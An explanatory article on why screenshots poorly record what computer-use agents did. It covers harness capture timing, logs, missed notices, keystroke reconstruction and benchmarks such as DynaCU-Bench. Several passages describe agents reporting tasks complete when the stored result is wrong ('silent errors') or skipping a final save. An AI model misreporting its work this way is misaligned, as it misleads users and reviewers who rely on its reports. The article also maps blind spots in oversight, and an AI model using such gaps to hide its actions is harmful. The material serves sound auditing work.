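# What screenshots of computer-use agent sessions fail to capture

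## How a computer-use session becomes a series of screenshots

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It can fill in forms, move files, buy things or answer email, even in programs that can't be automated any other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that can do this, and publish guides for developers who build agents on them. The model controls the computer through a separate program, the harness, which takes screenshots, passes them to the model, and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model specifies.

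After a session, the screenshots are often the main evidence of what the agent did. An auditor, a manager or the user may have little more than the screenshots in order, perhaps with a list of actions. They are easier to follow than most logs, but each one shows only what was on the screen at one moment.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a dental clinic emails a patient a link to its booking page, and the patient tells an agent to take the slot on Tuesday at 2:30. The session might need 18 actions: a few to open the message and follow the link, a dozen or so to pick the time and fill in a name, a birth date, a phone number and a reason for the visit, and a last click on "Confirm". In the simplest arrangement, which is roughly the one in Google's guide, each action passes through the same loop:

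1. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, along with the patient's instruction.
2. The model works out what to do next and returns a request, such as a left click at a given position.
3. The harness turns that request into real mouse or keyboard input.
4. The harness waits for the screen to settle, captures it again and sends the new picture to the model, which returns its next request.

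The loop ends when the model returns a closing message instead of an action.

The wait in step 4 is usually a guess. The harness in Google's sample code gives the page up to five seconds to load, then pauses for one more second. An example in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, pauses for half a second after a click. A sample command for OSWorld, a research benchmark of desktop tasks, sets the wait to three seconds. Nobody sets the whole capture interval (the time between one screenshot and the next), because it also includes the time the model takes to choose its next action.

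Harnesses also differ in what triggers a capture. Google's sample harness takes a screenshot at the end of every turn. With OpenAI's computer tool, the model returns an ordered list of actions, and OpenAI has the harness capture the screen once, after running the whole list. Anthropic makes the screenshot one of 17 tools that the model can call. A click or keystroke need only return a short text such as "OK", and a screenshot comes when the model requests one or when the developer has the harness attach one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short script, which the harness runs and which determines which screenshots come back. In most of these arrangements, several actions can run between frames. The same 18 actions could leave 19 frames or five, so anyone judging a session needs to know which kind of harness produced the record.

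### What one frame covers

A frame from a browser harness normally shows the viewport, the part of a page or document visible on screen. Google's sample code captures a browser page 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high. The image leaves out the tab bar and the address bar, so the code sends the page's address to the model separately as text. A desktop harness captures the full display, including the tab bar but not the contents of the other tabs. A browser capture can also miss some things a user would call part of the page. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that certain dropdown menus belong to the operating system and not to the page, so the model may be unable to see a menu it has to use. In the booking, that could be the list of reasons for the visit.

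The browser keeps an internal tree of the page's elements, called the DOM, which includes elements that aren't visible, such as hidden form fields and text further down the page. Some agents read the DOM. The browser tool in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* gives the model the page's structure alongside the screenshot, and OpenAI offers a toolset that returns page text. An agent with that kind of access may act on a sentence that appears in none of its screenshots. A reviewer who has only the screenshots would then find the action hard to explain, even though the agent had a good reason for it.

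### Frames seen, frames kept and the action log

The booking can leave three records that people easily confuse. The frames seen are the images that reached the model, and the frames kept are the images someone saved for a reviewer. The action log is the harness's list of the clicks, keystrokes and scripts it carried out.

The harness produces the frames the model sees during the run, as it sends each request. These frames are often smaller than the real screen because models accept images only up to a certain size. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display shrinks to about 5 pixels when the harness scales the picture down to 1,280 by 720. Anthropic's tool also lets the model request a close-up of one region of the screen at full resolution. If the harness saves only full-screen pictures, the reviewer may be unable to read small text that the model could read.

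Resending every screenshot with each request is expensive, so a harness may replace older ones with the words "[Image omitted]". In May 2026 Anthropic suggested keeping the latest three and removing older ones 25 at a time. With those settings, the 18-action booking would keep all its screenshots, but a session with 60 would end with about ten. Anthropic now advises against this on its newest models, where removing a screenshot invalidates the reasoning that the model produced after it. Harnesses built on the earlier advice are presumably still in use, and a reviewer who receives the final version of the conversation from a long session on one of them will get far fewer screenshots than the model saw.

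Screenshots are saved to disk only if the developer adds code to do it. Anthropic leaves the storage of screenshots and inputs to the developer, and OpenAI tells developers to hold images in memory during the loop. Saving can happen at the moment of capture or on a separate schedule. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) demonstrates an agent filling in a conference registration form on a rented virtual desktop. The harness records video from before the agent begins until after it finishes, while separate screenshots go to the model and a trace of the run goes to OpenAI's dashboard. OSWorld saves screenshots, actions and a video of each run in one folder. A video may well show a pop-up that the model never saw, which is useful for working out what happened but misleading if the reviewer assumes the agent had the same view.

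The harness writes one line in the action log per action. In Anthropic's sample code, each line holds the action's type, parameters and result, so the harness can only write it after the action. The line for the click on "Confirm" would give coordinates and a short acknowledgement, but would not name the button. The frame captured before the click shows the button but not the click, so the log line and the frame are of little use separately. Google's recent models add a short statement of intent to each request, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." This helps a reader, but it is the model's account of what it meant to click.

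The actions a model requests can differ from those the harness executes, and Google advises developers to log both. A user may refuse permission, or a failed action may cancel the ones planned after it. The harness in the conference-form demonstration ignores horizontal scrolls and middle clicks, which its virtual desktop does not support, and returns no error to the model. Before typing into a field, Google's sample code selects and deletes the existing contents, which the model did not request. In OpenAI's format, the status "completed" means that the model has finished writing the request, even if the harness has not yet carried it out.

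### Committing steps

Most of the 18 actions in the booking don't change the clinic's records. Scrolling, opening the page and typing a name usually change only what the browser holds. The click on "Confirm" is a committing step, which is an action that changes stored state or the outside world, such as sending, paying, saving or deleting. The committed state is what the server, database or disk holds after the step.

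Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, makes the same division formally. If w_t is the stored state after step t, a navigation step leaves it unchanged (w_t = w_{t−1}), and only committing steps can change it. Abrich estimates in this preprint that typical office workflows have 15 to 60 actions and one to three commits, so between one action in 60 and one in five is a committing step. Abrich gives the range while setting up the problem and cites no count of sessions for it, and Abrich's company, OpenAdapt.AI, makes tools for checking agents at these steps. The rough proportion is still plausible because office software tends to collect information in a draft or a form and act on it when the user presses one button, so most of the work is finding the right page and filling it in.

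The companies' safety advice is consistent with this. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to complete all the preparation, then stop for approval before a final action such as "Send", "Submit" or "Confirm Purchase". OpenAI lists actions that always need the user's confirmation, including deleting data, changing who can access an account, posting or sending something to a third party, and confirming a payment. A reviewer could start with either list when deciding what to look for.

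It is not always clear which steps count as committing. Opening an unread email usually changes a marker on the mail server, which is strictly a change to stored state, though few auditors would care. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, even before anyone submits the form. The number of committing steps in a session therefore depends partly on which changes the reviewer is responsible for.

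Because commits are rare, the number of frames in a record is a poor guide to its value. The booking record could contain 18 good frames of menus and form fields but lack the one taken after the click on "Confirm". Even that frame would show the clinic's page and not its database. Abrich argues that when the deciding fact is off-screen, the pixels carry no information about it beyond what the visible page already gives, so a more careful reviewer or a better image model cannot recover it. A confirmation page usually follows a successful save and is decent evidence of one, but by Abrich's argument, examining the screenshot more closely cannot add to that evidence.

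In OpenAI's conference-form demonstration, the agent's instructions are to finish when it sees the words "Registration Complete!". But the page comes from a basic file server with no database of registrations, so the screenshot shows a confirmation even though no registration was stored. This is harmless in a demonstration. For a proper test, OpenAI suggests comparing the submitted data with the intended data.

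### Silent errors

A silent error is a run that the agent reports as complete even though the saved result is wrong or the agent broke a rule. For example, the agent might report success when the clinic's database holds a booking for Thursday, two bookings, or none. A correct booking would also be a silent error if the agent had agreed to marketing messages that the patient had told it to refuse. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. Anthropic notes that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and recommends instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after each step.

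The silent error rate is the number of runs reported complete but wrong, divided by all runs. Abrich writes it, for M runs, as

SER = (1/M) Σ Aᵢ (1 − Cᵢ(1 − Pᵢ))

Here Aᵢ is 1 if the system accepted run i as complete, Cᵢ is 1 if the stored result is right, and Pᵢ is 1 if the run broke a rule. A run adds to the total only if the system accepted it and either the result was wrong or the agent broke a rule. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings, reports 70 as complete, and stops to ask for help on the other 30. If 14 of the 70 are wrong, the silent error rate is 14%, but 20% of the bookings reported complete are wrong. The second figure matters more to someone who has been told that a booking succeeded.

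Abrich also points out that, with this denominator, a system that never reports anything as complete has a silent error rate of zero. The rate means little without the share of runs that the system completed correctly and accepted. Abrich treats an agent with no checks around it as reporting success on every run it finishes, so every failure among those runs counts as silent. Computing the rate requires Cᵢ, and therefore some source of information about the committed state other than the agent's closing message. OpenAI similarly advises developers to check the actual outcome and not rely only on the model's final answer.

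### Where the gaps are

A screenshot record of the dental booking could miss something important in seven ways:

- A message can appear and vanish, or a group of actions can run, between two captures.
- A frame shows the text in a field but not the keys that produced it, so corrections and shortcuts may leave no trace.
- Copying, pasting and dragging can move data from one program to another without displaying it.
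- Some web pages send or save what a user types before anyone presses a button.
- Other tabs, covered windows and the rest of a long page lie outside the picture.
- The screen can change after a capture, so that a click lands on something the screenshot does not show.
- A page can display a confirmation when the server has stored something else, or nothing.

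## Actions and messages that fall between two screenshots

The agent may take several actions between two screenshots, or the software may show and remove a message. The action log usually records the actions, so a reviewer mainly misses seeing their effects. Messages are a harder problem because the log records only the agent's actions, not the software's responses.

### Grouped and scripted actions

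OpenAI's computer tool now captures the screen less often than it once did. Each call from the model now holds a list of actions, with a single screenshot at the end, whereas each call in a preview version held one action, according to the migration instructions in an earlier edition of OpenAI's guide *Computer use*.

In the dental booking, suppose the form is complete except for the phone number and a box, ticked by default, that agrees to marketing messages. The patient has told the agent to refuse those. The model has a screenshot of the form and returns five actions together:

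| Action | Screen after it | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Click the phone field | A cursor in the empty field | None |
| 2. Type the number | The number as typed | None |
| 3. Click the marketing box | The form as the agent will submit it | None |
| 4. Click "Confirm" | A loading symbol, perhaps a brief notice | None |
| 5. Wait two seconds | A thank-you page | One |

The record goes straight from the unfinished form to the thank-you page. Of the four missing screens, a reviewer would probably most want the one after action 3, which shows what the agent was about to submit. The action log records where the agent clicked on the box, but not whether the box was clear afterwards. If the click landed a few pixels off, the box stayed ticked, but the two screenshots would look the same either way. The screen after action 4 could matter too, because the clinic's page might briefly show a notice that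 the 2:30 slot has just been taken and the patient has been moved to 3:15. If the thank-you page doesn't repeat the time, the screenshots would miss the change.

A harness that follows OpenAI's advice on approvals would pause before action 4 in this list. The developer decides whether it also saves a screenshot at that point.

When an agent acts through scripts, the number of actions between two screenshots is harder to predict. OpenAI's sample tool description for GPT-6 Astra includes an instruction to "check the screen after a short group of actions", but sets no number. Scripts can also contain loops and conditions. A line that clicks "Next" until a certain word appears might click twice or 20 times, so a reviewer who has the script still may not know what the agent did. To record this, the harness would have to log each click and keystroke as the script produces it.

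Anthropic's interface also lets the model send actions in groups, called batch actions, and the model typically ends each batch by requesting a screenshot. The harness must run the actions in order, stop at the first failure and mark the rest as not executed, so a reviewer can at least see how far the batch got. Developers can limit the model to one action per turn, but this doesn't guarantee a screenshot for each action.

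The sample code in Google's *Computer use* could mislead a reviewer in a different way. After a turn with several actions, it attaches a copy of its one screenshot to the result of every action, so five actions produce five identical images. Someone skimming the conversation could easily conclude that the harness had checked the screen after each action. Every result also includes the final page address. If an action raises an error, the sample code notes it and continues with the next action, whereas Anthropic's would stop. A single "type" request can also click a field, enter the text and press Enter, which submits many forms.

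Batches of actions between two screenshots can be long. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on a model that mixes screen actions with typed commands, gives an average of 3.1 actions per batch. In one example, the model performs a run of 21 form-filling actions that stops at a dialog it could not predict. A single screenshot at the end of that run would miss 20 of the 21 resulting screens.

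Most of the screens that fall between two screenshots would show little of interest. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) lists the actions needed for each task in the OSWorld benchmark and groups those that an agent could carry out correctly from one screenshot, because every button and field they need is already visible. Grouping saves fewer steps in applications that often open new windows or pop-ups. The screens between grouped actions would therefore mostly show a half-completed form. But the grouping depends on whether a button is visible, not on what it does, and "Confirm" often sits just below the last field, so clicking it can be grouped with the typing. Grouping probably hides few important steps, but those few are likely to include submitting the form.

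This part of the gap is fairly easy to close. A harness can save a screenshot after every action and still send the model only the last one. This takes more storage and a little more time, but leaves the model's input unchanged. If saving every screenshot takes too much of either, saving one just before and one just after each step that commits a change would cover most of what a reviewer needs. Anthropic already advises developers who want human approval to check before each action in a batch, since one batch can complete a multistep operation. The harness could save a screenshot at the same point.

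### The odds of catching a short message

Many programs confirm or refuse something in a small notice that disappears by itself after a few seconds. Suppose the harness captures the screen every T seconds, and a notice appears at a random moment and stays for d seconds. The wait until the next capture is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and T, and the capture catches the notice if that wait is no longer than d. So

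P(caught) = min(1, d/T)

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI) & DynaCU-Bench*, put the interval between screenshots at three to five seconds for current agents. A notice that appears for two seconds would fall between screenshots 60% of the time at a five-second interval and a third of the time at a three-second interval.

Some agents are much slower. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed Gemini 3 Flash Preview at a medium reasoning setting in *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark of agents' speed. The model averaged 268 seconds and 32.5 steps per task, or a little over eight seconds per step. If each step produced one screenshot, the screenshots would miss about three quarters of notices that appear for two seconds.

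Intervals also vary within a session, which makes things worse. If the intervals are T₁, T₂ and so on, a notice escapes when it begins more than d seconds before the end of its interval, so

P(missed) = Σ max(0, Tᵢ − d) / Σ Tᵢ

If the intervals between screenshots alternate between one second and nine seconds, the average is still five seconds, but the screenshots miss a two-second notice 70% of the time. Long intervals take up more of the session, so more notices begin in them. For a given average, uneven intervals never lower the miss rate and often raise it.

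A bigger problem with the arithmetic is that captures don't fall at random. The harness usually takes them a set time after an action, and many notices are responses to actions. Say a notice appears a seconds after a click, and the capture comes w seconds after it. The frame shows the notice only if

a ≤ w ≤ a + d

If the timings are steady, a harness will either catch the notice every time or always miss it. Suppose the clinic's server takes 0.8 seconds to respond. A harness that captures after half a second will always be too early, while one that captures after two seconds will always catch the notice if it stays up for at least 1.2 seconds. A reviewer with 200 sessions from the same harness on the same site might find the notice in all of them or in none, and the 60% figure would describe neither case. The notice's absence from 200 records is therefore no better evidence that it never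 appeared than its absence from one. A developer could find out which case applies by triggering the notice on purpose and checking what the harness saved.

A screenshot can be taken too early to show the result of an action. Typical systems take two to three seconds to return a screenshot after issuing an action, which happens to give the software time to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster system that takes only 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one of its runs, an agent opened a "Save As" dialog, but the next screenshot did not show it. The dialog appeared in the following screenshot, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later without acting in between. A "Save As" dialog stays open until someone responds to it, but a two-second notice could have appeared and disappeared between those two screenshots. A faster harness may therefore leave a worse record unless its developer adds captures.

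Grouping several actions into one turn can instead make the screenshot come too late. Google's sample code pauses for one second after each action, so in a five-action turn, at least five seconds pass between the first action and the screenshot. A notice triggered by the first action may well have disappeared by then.

The simple formula works best for events that have nothing to do with the agent's timing, such as an incoming chat message, a calendar alert or a colleague's edit to a shared document. (The delay between a capture and the click based on it causes a different problem, which comes up under "Clicks based on an outdated screenshot".)

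### DynaCU-Bench

Bojie Li of the company Pine AI and Noah Shi of the University of Washington measured what agents lose by looking at the screen only at intervals. Their benchmark, DynaCU-Bench, has 100 browser tasks in ten categories, including video recordings, rotating banners, live dashboards, short-lived messages, phone calls and meetings. The best agent solved 38 of the tasks from screenshots alone, so Li and Shi overstate the difficulty when they describe them as tasks that screenshot-only agents cannot solve. A fixed check of the page's final state scores 93 tasks, a language model scores one, and the other six combine both methods.

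Li and Shi then gave the same agents an added observation layer, without retraining the models. It has three parts:

- A recorder samples the screen about three times a second and keeps a frame when more than 1% of the pixels have changed. The model receives up to five of these frames per step.
- When the computer plays sound above a set volume, a speech recognition program transcribes it.
- At each step the model writes a short description of what is new on the screen. This text stays in the conversation after the harness drops the images.

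If the screen is still and silent, the recorder and the transcriber add nothing. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model solved. For the five models with a full breakdown, it also shows how many of the ten tasks in the short-lived messages category each one solved.

| Model | Screenshots only | With the layer | Gain | Short-lived messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 82 | 44 | 4 → 9 |
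| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 57 | 20 | 2 → 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 69 | 48 | 0 → 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 45 | 9 | – |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 25 | 21 | – |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 | 65 | 40 | – |
| Grok-4-fast-reasoning | 19 | 47 | 28 | – |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 55 | 37 | 0 → 5 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 34 | 17 | 4 → 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22 | 64 | 42 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 18 | 42 | 24 | – |

Li and Shi summarise the gain as 17 to 48 points, with Gemini 3 Flash as the lone exception. It gained nine points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

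These models all predate the current generation. Newer ones would presumably score higher, but they still couldn't read a message that appears in none of their inputs.

Part of the gain comes from changes to the text the model receives, which the layer reorganises and supplements with a list of the page's elements from the DOM. When Li and Shi tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the new text but no extra frames, sound or descriptions, its score rose from 38 to 57. The added observation accounts for the other 25 points of its 44-point gain. Across the five models they tested this way, added observation contributed between 9 and 25 points. Some of that came from sound, which screenshots miss at any frame rate. In one meeting task, a speaker announces a new launch date, and the screenshot-only agent waited through all 15 of its permitted steps without learning it.

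Short-lived messages are the closest test of the gap between frames. One task is to click "Accept" on a cookie banner before the banner dismisses itself. Together the five models went from 10 successes in 50 attempts to 34, a large difference, though the result for any one model is unreliable. Claude scored nine with the full layer but four with a variant that discarded the written descriptions, a drop Li and Shi attribute to chance. They also don't report the text-only control for this category, so the list of page elements may have helped. A few pictures might be enough, since the recorder added only seven frames in total during Claude's run over these ten tasks. Choosing the frames cleverly made little difference, as Claude still solved eight of the ten with one frame a second or with frames picked at random.

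These scores are only a rough guide to what a reviewer would miss. An agent can fail the cookie task because no frame showed the banner, or because it saw the banner and clicked too late. The benchmark counts both as failures, but in the second case a reviewer could still see the banner in the screenshots.

### When extra frames hurt

Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the added frames, solving 45 tasks with them and 57 with only the rest of the layer. To find out why, Li and Shi took 50 tasks with visual content and varied only the extra images. The model solved 24 with no extra images, 18 with the usual frames and 17 with random noise in their place. They conclude that extra images make this model click less accurately, whatever the images show. This is plausible, but with 50 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

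The frames also don't explain everything that went wrong. On dashboards and short-lived messages combined, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 11 successes in 20 to two with the new text format alone, and to one with the full layer.

The frames that a harness saves for a reviewer don't have to go to the model, so a developer can record three frames a second without changing the agent's input.

### How common such events are

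DynaCU-Bench doesn't show how often an ordinary session contains a message that no frame captures. Li and Shi built its tasks to need motion or sound, so the share that agents fail reflects that choice. They also built a control set of 50 forms, tables and calculations, on which the recorder kept only seven extra frames, but this set is equally unrepresentative because its pages never change. On a further 12 tasks, with real terminal recordings and a different speech synthesiser, Claude solved 11 with the layer and 11 without it, which suggests that most of those tasks didn't need the extra input.

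Real office work presumably falls between the two sets. A form that keeps error messages displayed beside each field is close to the static pages. A mail program that shows "Message sent" for a few seconds, or a shared document that other people are editing, is closer to the moving ones. To estimate how often screenshots miss messages, researchers could record ordinary sessions continuously and count the messages that appear in the video but in none of the screenshots. It would help to count separately the messages about committing steps, such as a refused payment, because missing a notice about a new software version rarely matters.

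Until someone does that, a recorder like Li and Shi's is a reasonable precaution, and it need not take much storage. When Claude ran the whole benchmark, the recorder kept 211 frames across 481 steps, or about two per task, even though the pages were designed to keep moving. It would still miss anything that lasts less than about a third of a second. On web pages, a log of DOM changes could capture some of what it misses, since the log would hold the text of a notice that vanished before the next frame.

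## Keystrokes: how much can be recovered from a screen recording

Continuous video would catch most of the brief messages that screenshots miss, but it would not show the keyboard, so a reviewer has to infer the keystrokes from their effects. If a phone number appears in a field, the agent probably typed it. Saving a document with a keyboard shortcut, however, may have no visible effect.

AI developers also attempt this reconstruction, so that they can train agents on the screen recordings people post online, which don't include a record of keys and clicks. They build models to infer the missing inputs and test them on recordings for which they have the true inputs. The models' errors give a fair idea of how much of the input can be recovered from a recording.

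### How an inverse dynamics model works

An inverse dynamics model infers from screen video which keys and mouse actions produced it. Developers usually build and use one in four steps:

1. People work at a computer while a program records the screen and logs every input with its time.
2. The developers hide the inputs and train a model to predict them from the frames.
3. They test the model on recordings they held back, comparing its predictions with the log.
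4. They run it on videos that have no log and use its predictions instead.

The model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) needs only two pictures, the screen before an action and the screen after it. It returns the type of action, a position if the action has one, and any typed text.

An agent must choose its next action from what it has seen so far, whereas an inverse dynamics model can also use what happened afterwards. If o stands for a frame and a for an action, an agent estimates

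P(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The model that Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, trained on video games estimates

P(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ₊τ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where τ is how far it can see past the action. Its keyboard accuracy across six games was 39% with no later frames and 73% with an extra tenth of a second. Looking further ahead made little difference.

Games respond to a key almost at once. In office software, the evidence may come minutes later or not at all.

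### FDM-1

In February 2026, the San Francisco company Standard Intelligence introduced FDM-1, an agent trained on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen video. The company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* says its labelling model learned from 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings with known inputs.

Visible letters are easy to label because if a "K" appears, someone probably pressed K. A copy command is harder to label, and the developers say the model can label one only once the paste appears. The model therefore processes all the frames in a stretch of video together. It starts with every action blank, fills in the ones it is most confident about, and uses those labels to help fill in the rest. If nobody pastes before the recording ends, the copy presumably stays unlabelled.

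Standard Intelligence publishes no accuracy figures for individual keys, but it compared agents trained on the inferred labels with agents trained on the contractors' real inputs. The inferred labels gave better results for mouse movement and general use of an interface. Typing improved more slowly with the inferred labels than with the real inputs, and the company believes that noise in the labels caused this. This seems likely, because one wrong letter spoils a word, while a mouse path that is a few pixels off usually still reaches the button. The comparison is incomplete because the runs on contractor data stopped early.

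### VideoAgentTrek

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) reports separate scores for each type of action. The first of its two models looks for actions in ten-second clips, sampled at four frames a second, and marks the type, start and end of each one. The second takes up to 20 frames from each marked stretch and infers the content of the action, such as where a click landed or what someone typed.

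The first model was tested on 23 hours of held-back recordings containing 20,282 logged actions. The YouTube tutorials used to test the second model had no logs, so people judged 500 of its predictions by comparing the frames before and after each action. In the table, precision is the share of the first model's detections that were real, and recall is the share of real actions that it found.

| Action | Logged actions | Precision | Recall | Content judged correct |
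|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 14,247 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 71% of 324 |
| Scroll | 1,691 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 74% of 34 |
| Typing | 2,040 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 67% of 73 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 37% of 22 |
| Key press | 842 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 36% of 47 |

"Key press" presumably covers keys that enter no text, such as Enter, Tab and shortcuts. The model found only about 70 of the 842 key presses, and most of the key presses it reported had not happened. Even these scores are generous, because a detection counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the real action at all. The judges also accepted any content that would plausibly explain the change on screen.

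Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result to subtle visual evidence. The training data may also have contributed, since only 2,570 of its 771,945 events were shortcuts. The models are small and date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But a reviewer with one screenshot every few seconds has much less evidence than a model that is given four frames a second.

The labels were still useful for training. Adding them raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.8%. An agent can learn from a million steps even if many key presses are missing, but a reviewer often needs to know whether one particular key was pressed.

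### Two other models

The research group p(doom) has released a model that infers actions from ten frames covering about two seconds. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86 on 44 manually checked clips of Mac productivity software. The score is good, but the test was small and p(doom) doesn't break the result down by type of action. The VideoAgentTrek detector has an overall F1 of 0.78 but only 0.14 for key presses, so a model could easily score well overall and still detect key presses poorly. p(doom) also warns that its model can miss or invent actions that leave no visual evidence.

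Generalist-IDM, a model built by Choi and colleagues, had a keyboard accuracy of between 61% and 86% on six games from its training data. On games it had not seen, without further training, accuracy fell to 48% for Battlefield 6 and 28% for Ogu and the Secret Forest. Most keys in a game move something on the screen, so office shortcuts could well be harder to recover. The drop on unfamiliar games also suggests that a model may do poorly on software it has never seen, such as a clinic's in-house booking system.

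### Keystrokes sorted by what they leave on the screen

The overall scores mix keys that a better model could recover with keys that no model could. Sorting keystrokes by the visible trace they leave is more useful for a reviewer.

| Keystrokes | Example | What the screen shows | Can they commit something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that appears | A phone number in the booking form | The number | Usually not, unless the page saves as the user types |
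| A masked password | Signing in to the clinic's site | A row of dots | Not until the user submits it |
| A shortcut that opens something | F12 for "Save As" in some office programs | A dialog | Not by itself |
| A shortcut with no visible change | Ctrl+S or Ctrl+C in a document | Often nothing | Ctrl+S can; Ctrl+C only changes the clipboard |
| Enter, when it submits | Enter in the last field of the form | A new page or a sent message | Yes |

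Keystrokes are easiest to recover when they produce visible text, but the screen doesn't show how the text was entered. The same phone number could come from the keyboard, a paste or the browser's autofill. If the agent types the wrong birth date and corrects it before the next frame, the recording won't include the mistake. This rarely matters in an ordinary form.

A masked password field shows a reviewer that something was entered and perhaps how many characters it has. A successful sign-in shows that the password worked, which is usually enough. A form that sets a new password is more of a problem, because the screenshots cannot show the new password.

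Pressing Enter often causes an obvious change on screen, but it can be hard to tell that Enter caused it. A form's thank-you page looks the same whether the agent clicked "Confirm" or pressed Enter in the phone field, perhaps expecting only to move to the next line.

Ctrl+S is the most troublesome for an auditor because it can change a file without changing the picture. Some programs show a brief "Saved" message or remove a mark from the title bar, but others show nothing. Suppose the frames look the same whether or not the agent saved. By Bayes' rule,

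P(save | frames) / P(no save | frames) = [P(frames | save) / P(frames | no save)] × [P(save) / P(no save)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the frames add no information and the answer depends entirely on how often people save at that point. If they save 30% of the time, the best guess is always "no save", and a model that guesses this way will miss every save. If they save 70% of the time, the best guess is always "save", which will be wrong in the other 30% of cases. More training can improve the estimate of how often people save, but it cannot reveal whether a save happened in this session. An agent may also save at quite a different rate from the people in the training recordings.

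Later frames sometimes indicate whether a document was saved. If the agent closes the document and the program doesn't offer to save changes, either the agent or an autosave feature has probably saved it. A folder listing might also show a new modification time. This evidence can establish that a save took place, but not which key caused it.

If an application gives no visible sign that a document has been saved, screenshots from an agent that pressed Ctrl+S could be identical to those from an agent that forgot. A reviewer can't assume that the agent remembered. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), agents attempting 60 everyday tasks on Windows repeatedly completed all the earlier steps but left out the last one, such as clicking "Save" when exporting a PDF.

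### How often agents use shortcuts

The table gives a rough idea of how often this comes up. It shows the average number of shortcuts (key combinations such as Ctrl+S or Alt+F) per task for the same 60 tasks.

| Who did the tasks | Shortcuts per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 7.0 |
| Sighted people | 0.8 |
| Blind people using screen readers | 13.6 |

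With a mouse available, Claude used no shortcuts. It clicked menu items and toolbar buttons, and typed out long web addresses that people would usually paste. Invisible shortcuts were therefore not a practical problem for that agent in its normal mode on these tasks. But the model dates from 2025, and its behaviour changed completely when the researchers took away the mouse. Current agents may use shortcuts more, especially when they act through scripts, so a developer would need to check the agent in question.

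*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) provides another rough figure, from recordings of desktop office work. Of 1,550 actions, 70.8% were clicks, 8.7% were text entry and 7.2% were key commands, which include special keys as well as shortcuts. Many key commands only move the cursor or open a menu, so those that save or submit something must make up less than 7.2% of actions. They could still matter, because few actions of any kind save or submit something.

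### Ctrl+S and the Save button in a log

An action log records both ways of saving, but in forms that look unrelated: one line has the coordinates of a click and the other has a key combination. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, developed a labelling system called MAP that can connect them. It describes each action at four levels:

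- **Operation:** the physical input. Clicking "Save" is a "primary click" and Ctrl+S is a "shortcut", which MAP recognises from a dictionary of about 400.
- **Function and consequence:** what the action does and what changes as a result. The click selects a button and the shortcut invokes a program command, but both can have the consequence "save".
- **Method:** the procedure that the action belongs to, such as editing a document.
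- **Goal:** the outcome that the user wants from the task.

A reviewer who searches for the consequence "save" would find both actions. Fixed rules assign the operation and the function, while a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, chooses the consequence from a list, using the log but no screenshots. Its choices matched those of human annotators for 87% of actions on average, so some saves will have the wrong label. Even a correct "save" label means only that the action would normally save the file, since MAP does not check the disk.

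MAP also reports that 5.7% of actions by the agent with a mouse and 16.7% of actions by the keyboard-only agent had no recorded consequence in the interface. These figures don't measure the share of invisible keystrokes, because MAP can label a silent Ctrl+S as "save", which leaves it out of the count, and the count may include key presses that moved the focus without the log recording it.

Interpreting a keystroke also requires context. Shift+H types a capital letter in a text field, but with a screen reader running it can jump to another heading. The recorder that produced the A11y-CUA data therefore stores the active program, the window title and the focused element with each desktop input. For shortcuts, it also stores the likely intent, such as copy or save. A reviewer can then tell if an agent pressed Ctrl+S in the wrong document.

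### Why logging the keys is cheap

The model sends the harness each key to press, so the harness can log the keys directly, in a short line of text per action. A log of the 18-action booking would take up far less space than one screenshot. Reconstructing the keys from video takes a lot of computing power and still produces errors. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* reports about six seconds of processing per second of video on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At that rate, an hour-long session would take about six hours.

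The log should contain the keys that the harness sent, including any it added, such as the select-all and delete that Google's sample code performs before typing. It should also record the active window and focused element where the harness can read them. For agents, this supplies most of the keystroke information missing from a screen recording. The log leaves out anything a person types after taking over the session. Programs can also ignore keys they are sent, so confirming that Ctrl+S changed a file requires checking the file.

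### What recording typed secrets costs

A password field shows dots, but a plain action log contains the password itself. Anyone who can read the log could sign in as the patient, so the log and any copies in backups or debugging tools need at least as much protection as the account.

The harness can keep a password out of the log by storing it separately and filling it in when the model requests "the clinic password". The log then contains only the password's name, and the model never sees the password. If the model types the password itself, the harness can remove it from the log afterwards, but the stored conversation may still contain it.

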